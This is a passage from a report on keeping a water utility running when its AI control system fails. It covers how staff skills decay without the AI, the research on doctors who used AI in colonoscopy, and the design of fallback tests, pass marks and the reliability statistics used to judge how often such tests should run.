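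Manual skills fade without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots performed five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance was below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

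*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is the largest analysis of how fast skills fade, drawing on 457 reports. It found that people who stop using a skill lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed after about 13 months. If training cut a technician's errors from 40 to 10 in every 100 valve operations, 6.5 months without practice would bring them back to about 25. An earlier version of the analysis, Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), estimated that the whole gain disappears after one to two and a half years. These are averages over very different tasks, and people who have done a job for 20 years probably lose less. The analysis also covers only skills that involve movement, so it cannot show whether diagnosis fades faster.

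New skills can fade much sooner. In three experiments, Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. In the first experiment, which used a fixed sequence of 13 steps, students without a refresher made 11% of the possible mistakes at the end of training and 53% two weeks later. Experienced control-room staff should do better than these beginners, who had two hours of training, but a technician who learned to start a pumping station by hand in one afternoon is in much the same position.

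The studies support the distinction between manual and mental skills as a rough rule. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, suggests the more useful rule that people tend to retain facts and continuous, well-practised tasks, and to lose procedures with many steps in a required order. The water company can therefore expect its technicians to remember for years how to turn a valve, but within months they may forget the order in which to open five. Choosing which of 120 stations to visit first probably needs the most practice. None of these studies tested utility staff who had lost an AI system, so the company will have to test its own staff.

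### Doctors who had used AI

CISA and its partners warn that relying on AI can erode staff skills, but the best-known field evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

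The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall in detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Only 19 doctors took part. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had really lost skill. Sánchez's review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), concluded that the evidence of harm does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

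A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Colonoscopies with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
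|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with AI. After the AI was gone, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors in that study may have improved by gaining experience.

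This is reassuring but not conclusive. The Norwegian data are too few to rule out a fall to about 23% among experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the earlier study. Those doctors had also not measurably benefited from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

The two studies also measured different situations. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI for some patients. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had it, over a period in which most performed dozens of colonoscopies and could readjust. They suggest that any drop in performance may be temporary. The water company would lose its AI suddenly and need good decisions within the hour, so a temporary drop could matter as much as a permanent one.

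*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the evidence on deskilling "nascent" and proposes a stricter measure, which compares people's unaided decisions after using an AI with the decisions they would have made if they had never used one. The water company could estimate this difference by having half its new planners work without the AI for their first six months, then giving all of them the same unaided test. With perhaps four new planners a year, the company would need a long time to collect enough results for a clear answer.

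### Taking over without a picture of the system

Even staff who have kept their manual skills are at a disadvantage in the first minutes after taking over from an AI. Someone who has been running a process by hand has a mental picture of it, made up more of predictions and earlier decisions than of readings. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science about flying without automation. Building it takes time. Bainbridge noted that people in manually controlled plants might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but staff who take over from an AI get no such time to prepare.

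Suppose the water company's AI crashes at 03:00, when one reservoir is 45% full and falling. The screen shows the level, but it does not show that the AI was delaying the refill until 04:00 because a pump at the next station is out for repair. The supervisor may start the refill immediately and leave another district short of water, or assume the level is normal for the hour and do nothing.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a main leaks 100 cubic metres an hour, the AI may pump 300 into the reservoir instead of 200, and the level looks normal. When the fixed schedule takes over and pumps 200, the level starts to fall. The staff will probably suspect the schedule, because that is what just changed.

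The decision step of the fallback mechanism should include the time staff need to work out what state the system is in. In the chlorine example, if the decision took 30 minutes instead of 10, the whole response would take 72 minutes instead of 52, which is too long when high demand leaves only 60.

Checking 120 sites for one minute each takes two hours. To shorten the search, the control room needs a list that ranks reservoirs by the hours left before each reaches its minimum. If ten have less than six hours, the supervisor can examine those ten in 20 minutes. SCADA can calculate the list without the AI. The AI can also send its plan for the next 12 hours to a local printer every hour, with a short reason for anything unusual. If staff suspect that the AI's output is wrong, they should treat the printout only as a record of the AI's plan.

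### Keeping the skills alive

Researchers have measured short refreshers more directly than any other remedy. A week after the training, Frank and Kluge gave most of their students a refresher of about 30 minutes, and they tested everyone a week later. The table shows the mistakes in that final test as a share of the maximum possible.

| Refresher | Steps in a fixed order | Steps that depend on a reading | Two sequences at once |
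|---|---|---|---|
| Four practice runs, with the manual available | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One test run under pressure | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises about the steps | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Practice had the lowest share of mistakes every time, though not every difference was statistically significant. It gave students four attempts instead of one, which may explain part of its advantage. The 2022 review found that any refresher is better than none, but that even practice does not prevent all skill decay.

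No study here establishes the best interval between refreshers. If accuracy fades steadily at the rate in the 2025 meta-analysis, staff lose about 23% of their gains between quarterly refreshers and about 92% between yearly ones. The exact figures depend on the task, but quarterly refreshers are a much better starting point than yearly ones. The company can then lengthen the interval for tasks on which staff make few mistakes.

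Scheduled shifts without the AI would give control-room staff practice on the real system. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, and *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper by a European medical society, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. These recommendations are not measured results, and the best support for them is indirect. In *Flying the Needles*, pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely.

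If the water company has five shift teams and each works one shift a quarter without the AI, that makes 20 shifts a year. Assuming each switch costs $2,000 in electricity and staff time, the total is $40,000 a year. The AI should keep producing schedules in the background so that staff can later learn from how these differ from their own. Managers must also accept that the staff's schedules will cost more, so that staff aren't afraid to practise. In a survey reported in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots said they avoided flying by hand for fear of setting off alerts in the software that monitors their flights.

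Such shifts mostly fall on ordinary days, so staff need a simulator to practise for storms and burst mains. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, although fast reactions require a realistic one. According to the 2022 review, retaining complex skills depends less on physical realism than on whether the exercise makes trainees think as they would on the job. A program that replays last winter's worst storm from the company's own records, with the AI's decisions removed, might be enough to practise planning.

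Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, tested a virtual-reality refresher on 24 trainee technicians in the chemical industry. The trainees made fewer errors and responded faster in emergency scenarios. The study is small, but it is closer to the water company's situation than most. The exercises should also vary. In Casner's study, pilots whose airlines had them practise with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than other pilots, possibly because the training repeated a few familiar faults.

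Teams can forget how to share information and coordinate even when their members keep their individual skills. The 2022 review found no studies of team refreshers for complex tasks. Vogel and colleagues have since tried one with 45 people in the chemical industry, over three on-the-job sessions, and the results were promising. At the water company, the obvious skill to refresh this way is the telephone routine between crews and the control room, with its call every two minutes.

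Written procedures are inexpensive to produce and suit tasks with a fixed order, such as starting a pump by hand. A laminated sheet inside the station door would probably have prevented many of the students' mistakes, since they took their final test without the manual. But procedures cannot cover every fault. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. The sheet should give the steps for each pump, and staff should practise deciding which pump to start.

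The company could recall retired staff who once ran the stations by hand, but the studies described here did not measure how well this works. Ten retirees working 20 hours a week could cover about eight sites. Someone who left two years ago may still have good manual skills but know nothing about the new housing estate or the variable-speed pumps. The company would have to keep the retirees' contact details current, check their fitness and arrange their access before an emergency. It might get more from the retirees by paying them to spend a day each quarter teaching the 16 technicians who have never run a station without automation.

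## What an annual test should consist of

The water company's plan contains many figures that nobody has measured. It assumes that SCADA can replace a wrong chlorine dose in two minutes, that fixed rules can deliver 82,000 cubic metres a day, and that 34 technicians can keep 50 stations running by hand. No single test can check all of these assumptions, so the company needs several kinds, from reading the plan at a desk to running the whole service without the AI.

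### Seven kinds of test

The tests in this table become broadly more realistic, and more expensive, from top to bottom.

| Test | A fault it could reveal | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | The procedure names an engineer who left in March | Staff cannot follow the procedure |
| Tabletop exercise | Two managers each expect the other to order the switch | A valve has seized |
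| Simulator | Staff refill the wrong reservoir first in a storm | The road to a station floods in the same storm |
| Component test | A standby pump does not start | The pump starts, but the control room cannot command it |
| Staff deciding in parallel with the AI | The staff's schedule would empty a hilltop reservoir | The switch away from the AI does not work |
| Live test of one site | The station returns to a schedule written in 2023 | Several stations on fixed rules compete for the same water |
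| Live test of the whole service | Calls from field crews overload the control room | Stored login details expire on the third day |

Somebody who did not write the plan should do the document check, because the writer will fill any gaps from memory. The checker rings every phone number, confirms that the backup's software licences are still valid, and looks for a printed plan wherever staff would need one.

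In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through a scenario without touching equipment. This is a good way to find out who thinks they are in charge, but it gives poor estimates of how long a response would take, because nobody does the work, such as driving a crew across the city. A simulator shows how long people take to decide. A component test operates one real part, such as a generator or a dosing pump. Engineers call it a proof test when its purpose is to reveal a fault that would otherwise stay hidden until the part was needed.

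In a parallel test, control-room staff draw up their own schedules and doses from the same readings as the AI, without seeing its output, while the AI stays in control. The conditions are real and customers face no extra risk. But the levels on the screen result from the AI's decisions. If the staff's schedule pumps 100 cubic metres an hour too little into a reservoir, the real level does not fall, although after 12 hours the schedule would have left the reservoir with 1,200 cubic metres less water than the screen shows. The test therefore needs a spreadsheet to calculate the level that the staff's decisions would have produced.

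The AI can hide faults in a live test of one site in much the same way. If one station returns to a poor fixed schedule and runs short of water, the AI still controls the other 119 sites and can send it more. Only a live test of the whole service shows how 120 sets of fixed rules work together.

### Four existing tests worth copying

Regulators and industries already hold regular tests of this kind. None of the four described here was designed for the loss of AI, but the water company can borrow from each.

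The closest model is NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* (EOP-008-2), a mandatory standard for the organisations that run the North American transmission grid. Their plans for losing a control centre must bring a backup fully into use within two hours, and the backup must not depend on the main centre. Every year they must measure the time from a simulated loss until the backup is fully working, and show that the backup works for at least two continuous hours.

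The standard also grades violations by severity. A test of an hour and three quarters is a minor violation, but one of less than half an hour is as serious as holding no test. Failing to measure the transition time is a high-level violation, even if the backup then works perfectly. However, the standard does not require a test at peak demand, without notice or across a shift change. Two hours would also be too short for the water company. Its reservoirs hold 9.6 hours of average demand even at their lower level, so a bad schedule could go unnoticed for longer than the test.

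The rules for US hydroelectric dams are stricter about equipment. According to the July 2026 text in eCFR, at least once a year dam owners must spill water through each spillway gate, which releases flood water, test the gates' standby power under load, and send the regulator, FERC, a verified statement. FERC staff can order an owner to open a gate on standby power during an inspection.

FERC's *Annual Spillway Gate Operation Certificate* (2014), the form for recording these tests, asks for the motors' voltage and current measured while they move the gate, not their design values. A company that keeps these measurements can notice a motor working harder each year before it fails. The water company can apply the same principle by testing every site instead of a sample and running its generators with the pumps connected. The dam rule also counts opening a gate in regular operation as a test.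 Similarly, a real loss of AI could replace part of a test if somebody recorded the times.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation SCI requires stock exchanges and other important market systems to involve other organisations in their tests. Each must identify the members it needs to keep a fair and orderly market running on its backup. Those members must take part in tests at least once every 12 months, and the exchanges must coordinate the tests across the industry, according to eCFR's *SCI entity business continuity and disaster recovery plans testing requirements*. The recovery plans must aim to restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption and trading by the next business day, according to eCFR's *Obligations related to policies and procedures of SCI entities*.

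The industry held its 2023 joint test at a weekend, because testing while the markets are closed protects real trades. Markets Media (2023) reported that more than 80 organisations made themselves available, and that firms practised working from backup sites and with backup communications. A water company operates continuously, so it has no closed period for testing, but it can still copy the requirement to involve the outside organisations it depends on, such as its electricity supplier and telephone company.

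Every two years, NERC's information-sharing centre holds GridEx, an exercise in responding to attacks on the power grid. On 18 and 19 November 2025, more than 370 organisations practised responding to simulated cyber and physical attacks, and executives held a tabletop exercise the next day, according to the American Public Power Association (APPA, 2025). Participation had grown by 48% since 2023. Small utilities could use a version with two short scenarios and ready-made events, which Graham (2025) recommended in *GridEx VIII* for companies without enough staff for the full exercise.

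GridEx has mostly found problems between organisations. In 2021, participants found that communications were "severely strained" and could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*. In 2025, one scenario involved drones over a nuclear plant's switchyard, and utilities were unsure which detection equipment they could legally use, Utility Dive reported. A company testing only its own pumps would not have found either problem. But simulated events cannot reveal a seized valve. Graham notes that the tabletop version can count towards some of NERC's requirements for testing cyber response plans, so a company can meet those requirements without touching any equipment.

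### Why testing one system at a time misses faults

ASD's ACSC recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because isolating only one or a few may not reveal every dependency. Suppose the water company has two servers that check passwords, one at head office and one at the treatment works. When engineers cut the control room off from head office, the server at the treatment works takes over. The next month, they cut off the treatment works instead, and the head office server takes over. Both tests succeed, but if the company lost both connections at once, nobody could log in.

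Eight outside connections can fail in 255 different combinations, too many to test separately. Cutting all eight at once will show whether the system depends on any of them, and engineers can then restore the connections one by one to find out which.

The test is useful only if the cut is complete. A forgotten mobile modem could keep one computer connected to the internet and let the company pass a test it should have failed. The Australian guide suggests regularly checking from both sides whether computers on the critical network can still reach those outside it. The observers should run this check before they start timing the test.

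Even a test that cuts a system off completely misses faults that appear only when a component partly fails. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), a presentation by a large US grid manager, describes a failed link between control centres that left two servers each acting as the main one. Their databases stopped matching, and the energy management system needed a cold start. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* lists a 2023 loss of monitoring after one firewall only partly handed over to another. In both cases, engineers who tested the pair by switching off one machine might have seen a perfect handover.

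The water company should therefore also test a one-way break, in which the AI can send targets but receives no new readings. Its heartbeat signal may look normal while its schedule becomes less suitable. Engineers can test this at one station with little risk, since the station's controller should reject targets based on old data.

### The dispute over live tests

The objection to live tests is that they can cause the outage they are meant to prevent, and there is some evidence for this. In another case that PJM describes, no test was intended, but routine maintenance on one control centre's backup power supply knocked out a firewall. Data stayed blocked even though the secure connection appeared to be active. Isolation can also disrupt neighbouring companies, because it interrupts automatic exchanges between their systems and creates manual work.

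Supporters of live tests reply that avoiding them leaves the fault in place. Instead of finding it on a quiet day with full reservoirs, the company may find it at night during a heatwave, when the engineer who understands the switch may be on holiday.

The choice depends on how likely each kind of harm is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the switch has a hidden fault, which would cost $2 million if the company discovered it during a real loss. If a loss serious enough to expose the fault happens once every four years, leaving it undiscovered costs an average of

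10% × 25% × $2 million = $50,000 a year.

Suppose a live test costs $20,000 to run and has a 1% chance of causing $500,000 of harm. Its average cost, including that risk, is $25,000. This is less than the $50,000 it would save on average if it found the fault, so the test is worth doing. It would not be worth doing if the chance of harm were above 6%, or if serious losses happened less than once every eight years.

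These figures are invented, but they show what the two sides need to argue about. A company can do little about how often its AI fails, but it can make a test much safer than a real loss by choosing the day, filling the reservoirs, bringing in extra staff and keeping a working AI ready to resume control. NERC's standard allows the same precaution, because the test only simulates the loss of the main control centre. The standard also does not require a third control centre during planned outages of up to two weeks, so it allows short periods with less protection than usual.

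For the water company, the extra strain is small. Suppose demand totals 80,000 cubic metres on a hot July day and reaches 5,000 an hour for four hours in the evening. The company can pump at most 3,667 an hour with the AI and 3,417 with the fixed rules. Using the fixed rules throughout the peak would take an extra 1,000 cubic metres from the reservoirs, or 1.3% of their usable storage.

The objection is much stronger where staff cannot undo a mistake in time. Nobody should disconnect a ventilator from its normal controls to test the backup while a patient depends on it. A hospital can run that test on an artificial lung, and a railway can test on an empty line at night. If the water company could not reconnect its AI or start another water source before a reservoir ran dry, it would have to shrink the test until it could.

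### When a simulator is enough

A simulator is enough when the company wants to learn how people make decisions and the physical equipment has passed its own tests. It is also the only reasonable way to practise responding to a chlorine dose low enough to endanger customers.

The company first has to check that the simulator behaves like the real network. It can replay last July's busiest day and compare the calculated reservoir levels with the recorded ones. If the simulated reservoirs end the day within 5% of the real levels, the staff's results are probably a fair guide to how they would perform on the real network. If the simulator leaves out a housing estate, it will understate demand, and staff can pass the exercise with decisions that would empty the real reservoir.

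The type of test should also depend on how much the company relies on the AI. When an AI only forecasts demand or suggests repairs, the company can hide its output from planners for a day and see how they manage, without taking any equipment out of service. An AI that sets targets for 120 sites needs a live test, because a simulator contains only the connections its builders knew about. They could easily leave out a satellite clock, for example, but Control Global's *Why won’t NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?* cites a 2025 NERC lesson in which a failed satellite clock left a company without monitoring and control.

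### A year's programme

The water company already runs quarterly practice shifts without the AI, and staff know about them in advance. The programme below adds harder conditions. It is designed for a control-room shift of three people and a test team of five: a director, a safety officer and three observers.

| When | Test | Length | People | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second week of January | Document check | 2 days | 2 | 32 |
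| Second week of February | Tabletop exercise: an attack on the AI's vendor as a storm approaches | 3 hours | 15, plus outside organisations | 45 |
| March and September | Simulator: storms, burst mains and wrong forecasts | 4 hours per team | All five shift teams, twice | 120 |
| Every month | Component and live tests at ten sites | 1 day per site | 2 technicians, for 2 hours at each site | 480 |
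| First two weeks of May | Staff deciding in parallel with the AI | 2 weeks | 1 extra person on every shift | 336 |
| A weekday in June, drawn by lot | Live: a plausible but wrong chlorine dose | 4 hours | The shift and the test team | 32 |
| A hot weekday in July | Live: loss of the AI at peak demand | 17:00 to 22:00 | The shift, the test team and 8 technicians on standby | 80 |
| A weekday in October, drawn by lot | Live: loss of the AI, the vendor and all outside networks | 30 hours | The shift, the test team, 9 technicians in the field for 6 hours and 4 on standby for the rest | 390 |
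| The following week | Return to AI control | 5 days | 2 | 80 |

The total is about 1,600 hours, slightly less than one full-time employee works in a year. The wages cost around $72,000, much less than the $200,000 a year assumed for a second AI. If the company fails one of the cheaper tests in the spring, it should fix the problem before a live test that depends on the same equipment or procedure.

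At each site, technicians remove the signal that permits AI control and watch the controller return to its fixed rules. They start every pump, including the standby ones, and run them from the generator if the site has one. The site then stays on its fixed rules for a day. Testing ten sites a month covers all 120 every year.

The February exercise should include the organisations the company would need in a real emergency: its electricity and telephone suppliers, a hospital and the neighbouring water company. Halfway through, the director can announce that normal telephones have stopped working. FERC recommended that training for restoring the power grid include such failures and the staff who would collect readings in the field.

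Past incidents make better simulator scenarios than invented ones. In one case in NERC's guide, a routine quarterly update introduced an error into a grid model, and the software that balances supply and demand sent invalid instructions to generators. The water company could imitate this in a scenario set the day after a vendor's update, giving staff a schedule based on a demand forecast that is 20% too low in one district.

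In the June test, the AI really adds too much chlorine, which is safer than adding too little. Without telling the shift, the test team makes the AI's chlorine sensor read 0.3 milligrams per litre too low. The AI raises the dose from 1.5 to 1.8, which brings the sensor reading back to the usual 0.7. The water actually contains 1.0, still far below the US maximum of 4.0. The staff can discover the error from the independent sensor or from the simple model, which still recommends 1.5.

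Technicians test the automatic switch for low chlorine separately, by sending it a false low signal while the real dose stays normal. The control system should respond by changing to the season's fixed dose, which is slightly higher.

In July, the director stops the AI's heartbeat signal at 17:00, just as demand rises. The shift knows that a test will happen on a hot day that month, but not which day. The company holds its reservoirs at 70% on every possible test day, in both July and October, so that the preparations don't reveal the date.

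The October test starts at 10:00, when the supervisor gets a phone call saying that this is a test, that attackers have reached the vendor's network, and that the isolation plan applies. The vendor has agreed not to answer calls. Staff cut the links to the AI, the internet, the office and neighbouring companies. They also restart one computer of each type and log in again, because stored addresses and passwords could otherwise hide a missing server for two days.

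From 11:00 to 17:00 the control room also loses contact with 50 stations, and nine technicians run these by hand and visit some of the other 70. The afternoon shift takes over at 14:00, when many readings are only on paper. If the morning shift forgets to mention that someone has closed a valve, the test will probably reveal the omission within a few hours. The remaining 23 hours include a night, when the reservoirs should refill, and a morning peak.

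In a real return to AI control after months of isolation, each stage would last at least a week. The AI misses only 30 hours of data in the October test, so the company can practise the same stages in five days. Staff enter the paper readings on the first day, compare the AI's schedule with their own on the second, and then return first ten, then 40, then all 120 sites to AI control. The test team puts the wrong time on one of the paper readings to see whether anybody notices. It also checks that no station is accepting targets from both the AI and the fixed schedule, as could happen after a fault like the one with PJM's two servers.

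### Stopping a test and protecting customers

The safety officer's only job is to watch the limits and stop the test if necessary. The director cannot overrule a decision to stop. The observers record times and actions without helping, because a hint can turn a failure into a pass. One of them should come from another water company, so that their promotion doesn't depend on the result.

The safety officer stops the test if any reservoir is within three hours of reaching its minimum level, or if two chlorine readings in a row at the contact tank outlet are below 0.4 or above 3.0 milligrams per litre. The officer also stops it if a hospital reports low pressure or there is a real emergency, such as a large fire or a burst main. Losing contact with the control room for ten minutes ends the test too, because the officer can no longer tell whether the other limits still hold. Everyone taking part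 knows a phrase that means a problem is real and not part of the exercise.

The company has to be able to stop the test quickly. It checks beforehand that it can reconnect the AI within 30 minutes. It may return all 120 sites to the AI at once, since the AI was working normally when the test began. If the AI cannot resume control, the staff keep operating on fixed rules, with the extra water in storage. Automatic protections, such as the low-chlorine switch, stay on throughout the test.

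Hospitals and households that depend on water for medical treatment know the possible dates, and two tankers stand ready near the hospital that would be hardest to supply. During the live tests, staff take water samples by hand every hour to measure chlorine. The company postpones a test if forecasters expect a storm or a thaw, or if an important pump is out for repair. Live tests therefore always take place in fairly good conditions, so the simulator tests have to cover the bad ones.

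### Pass marks

The company should take its pass marks from the plan and write them down before the test. Otherwise a manager who sees that a switch took 70 minutes may decide that 70 minutes was acceptable.

| Measure | Wrong dose, June | Peak demand, July | Isolation, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 25 minutes | 15 minutes | Not measured, because a call starts the test |
| Time to switch after that | 12 minutes | 60 minutes, at all 120 sites | 60 minutes to cut every outside link |
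| Service delivered | Chlorine between 0.5 and 2.0 milligrams per litre | All demand met, with normal pressure in every district | At least 16,250 cubic metres pumped during the six hours by hand, with pressure in every district |
| Errors | None that could harm customers | None that could harm customers | None that could harm customers, and at most 10 in every 100 valve operations |
| Staff hours | No extra staff called in | No extra staff called in | At most 54 hours of field work in the six hours, and no one on duty for more than 12 hours |

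The test should measure detection time up to the point when somebody acts on the problem, because an alarm alone protects nobody. Starks (2026) reported in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that CISA's testers got into both a water facility and a government organisation in simulated attacks. The water facility quickly detected and blocked them, but the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Both could have passed a test that counted only alerts.

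In June, staff also have to confirm by hand that the water leaving the contact tank is safe, which is planned to take 15 minutes. With this check included, the whole response should take no more than 52 minutes. The company has only 60 minutes when demand is high, so a 65-minute response is a failure even though the test harmed no one.

The company measures service by what the pumps deliver, because full reservoirs would keep customers supplied even if the crews pumped nothing. At average demand, customers would use 18,750 cubic metres during the six hours of manual operation, and the reservoirs hold 52,500 at the start. The 16,250 cubic metres in the table is six hours' worth of the 65,000 a day in the mitigation plan. The minimum service level of 60,000 a day would require 15,000 in six hours, so a result of 15,500 would meet the minimum but show that the plan was too optimistic.

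Storage results also need correcting, because the tests start with the reservoirs at 70%, and they would usually be nearer 40% in a real loss of the AI systems. A reservoir should fail the test if it loses more than 40% of its usable storage, since it would have reached its minimum from its usual starting level.

Staff hours show whether the company could keep running stations by hand for longer than the test lasts. The plan expects each technician to work 44 hours a week while 50 stations run by hand. If the six-hour stage takes 81 hours of field work instead of 54, the same technicians would need to work 66 hours a week in a real isolation. They could therefore deliver every cubic metre in October but be exhausted by the second week of a real isolation.

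## How much one test a year can prove

If the water company passes its October test, it knows that its backup worked that day. The AI may not fail until the following June. In those eight months, a pump could seize, a vendor could change a setting and two of the best technicians could retire. The value of the October result by then depends mainly on how fast such problems build up and how many of them the test could have revealed.

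### Faults that stay hidden between tests

Suppose faults arise in a backup at a steady rate of r per year, and nobody notices them until a test, which takes place every T years. Staff then repair them at once. If rT is small, the chance that a fault arises between two tests is about rT. It is equally likely to arise early or late in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The backup is therefore unavailable for a fraction of the time equal to about

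rT/2.

This is a standard estimate in industrial safety, and Lundteigen and Rausand derive it in full in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. If r is 0.1, or one fault every ten years, yearly testing leaves the backup unavailable about 5% of the time and monthly testing about 0.4%. A fault found in a yearly test has been there for six months on average, so the company has probably been relying on a broken backup for about that long.

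The estimate is too high when faults are frequent. The exact fraction, if faults arise at random, is

1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT).

| Faults per year (r) | Yearly test, estimate | Yearly test, exact | Monthly test, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 21% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 150% | 68% | 12% |

A rate of three faults a year is plausible. A backup has that rate if it needs 30 parts to work and each part fails once in ten years on average. If the company tests it once a year, the backup is broken about two thirds of the time.

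The same arithmetic applies to the company's 120 sites. If the backup at each site develops a fault once in ten years and technicians test each site yearly, about six sites have a hidden fault on average. The chance that all 120 backups would work is about one in 400, so the plan should never depend on every backup working. Testing ten sites a month keeps the number of faulty sites close to six all year. Testing all 120 in one week would give the same average, but the number would climb from zero just after the tests to about 11 just before the next ones.

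Slow repairs can cancel the benefit of frequent tests. To account for repairs, Lundteigen and Rausand add the fault rate multiplied by the repair time to the probability that equipment is unavailable. If a replacement pump takes three months to arrive, that adds 2.5% to the 0.4% from monthly testing. A spare pump in the warehouse would then help more than any change to the test schedule.

### Faults that the test cannot reveal

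The formula assumes a perfect test. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen say this means the test conditions are identical to those of a real emergency, the test reveals every hidden fault and causes none, and repairs leave the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough. The water company's live tests don't meet the first assumption, because the company postpones them when forecasters expect a storm.

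Engineers call the share of hidden faults that a test can reveal its coverage, c. The remaining faults stay until a fuller test or a real emergency, which might come only every L years. The backup is then unavailable for about

crT/2 + (1 − c)rL/2.

For example, technicians might test a standby pump by running it for two minutes without sending water into the network. This reveals a failed motor but not a blocked pipe or an outdated level setting. Running the pump for a day to supply its district under the fixed rules will reveal most of those faults too. The table assumes that the short test reveals 60% of faults and the long one 90%, that a fault arises once in ten years, and that the rest are found only every ten years. The figures are calculated exactly because rL is too large for the simple formula.

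| Test | Share of time the backup is unavailable |
|---|---|
| Short test, yearly | 20% |
| Short test, monthly | 18% |
| Long test, yearly | 9% |
| Long test, monthly | 5% |

Running the short test twelve times as often barely helps, because it misses the same faults each time. Switching to the long test once a year cuts the unavailable time by more than half. A company with a fixed budget should usually make its test cover more before running it more often.

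The company can only estimate a test's coverage, using its own fault records. Rausand and Lundteigen multiply each fault type's share of all faults by the chance that the test would detect that type, then add up the results. Suppose half of the recorded faults were mechanical, and the short test would have caught 90% of them. Another 30% were wrong settings, and the test would have caught half of those. The remaining 20% appeared only when several stations ran on fixed rules together, and the test could not have caught any of them. The estimated coverage is 45% + 15% + 0%, or 60%.

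The method tends to overestimate coverage because its records omit any type of fault that no test or emergency has yet exposed.

### What a run of passes shows

Repeated success gives weaker evidence than people tend to expect. If a backup fails with probability p each time, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set the 95% upper limit at the value of p for which such a perfect record would have only a 5% chance. That value is

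1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Passes in a row, with no failure | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

A single pass alone cannot rule out a very poor backup, since one that fails 95% of the time would still pass once in 20 attempts on average. This doesn't mean that the backup will probably fail next time. The company has other reasons for confidence, such as the component tests and the engineers' understanding of the design, but the yearly pass adds little to them numerically.

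Waiting 59 years would not solve the problem, because by then the company would have replaced its AI, its pumps and all its staff, probably several times, so the tests would not be repeats of one trial. Even if only half of the relevant equipment, software and people changed each year, a test from three years ago would have covered just an eighth of what the company relies on now. The tests may also be less independent than they look. Ten passes on dry weekdays are poor evidence about a storm, and a June test with one three-person shift is weak evidence about the other four shifts.

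The company can learn faster by pooling test results from similar equipment. If all 120 sites had the same design and passed, the upper limit for a typical site would be 2.5% after a single year. But those 120 passes would not count as 120 tests of SCADA, which all the sites share. Failures are useful too, because they help the company estimate r, the fault rate used in the other formulas. If the yearly round finds faults at 11 of the 120 sites, r is about 0.1.

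Recording measurements, rather than only pass or fail, also gives more evidence from each test. If the limit is 60 minutes, three passes in which the switch took 20, 22 and 21 minutes are better evidence than three passes at 58 minutes, although both sets count the same in the table.

### Emergency diesel generators

Few backups have been measured as thoroughly as the emergency diesel generators at US nuclear power plants. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) analyses their records from 1998 to 2022 and compares them with the industry's standard failure rates. The 234 generators in the main group started about 16 or 17 times each in 2022, mostly in tests.

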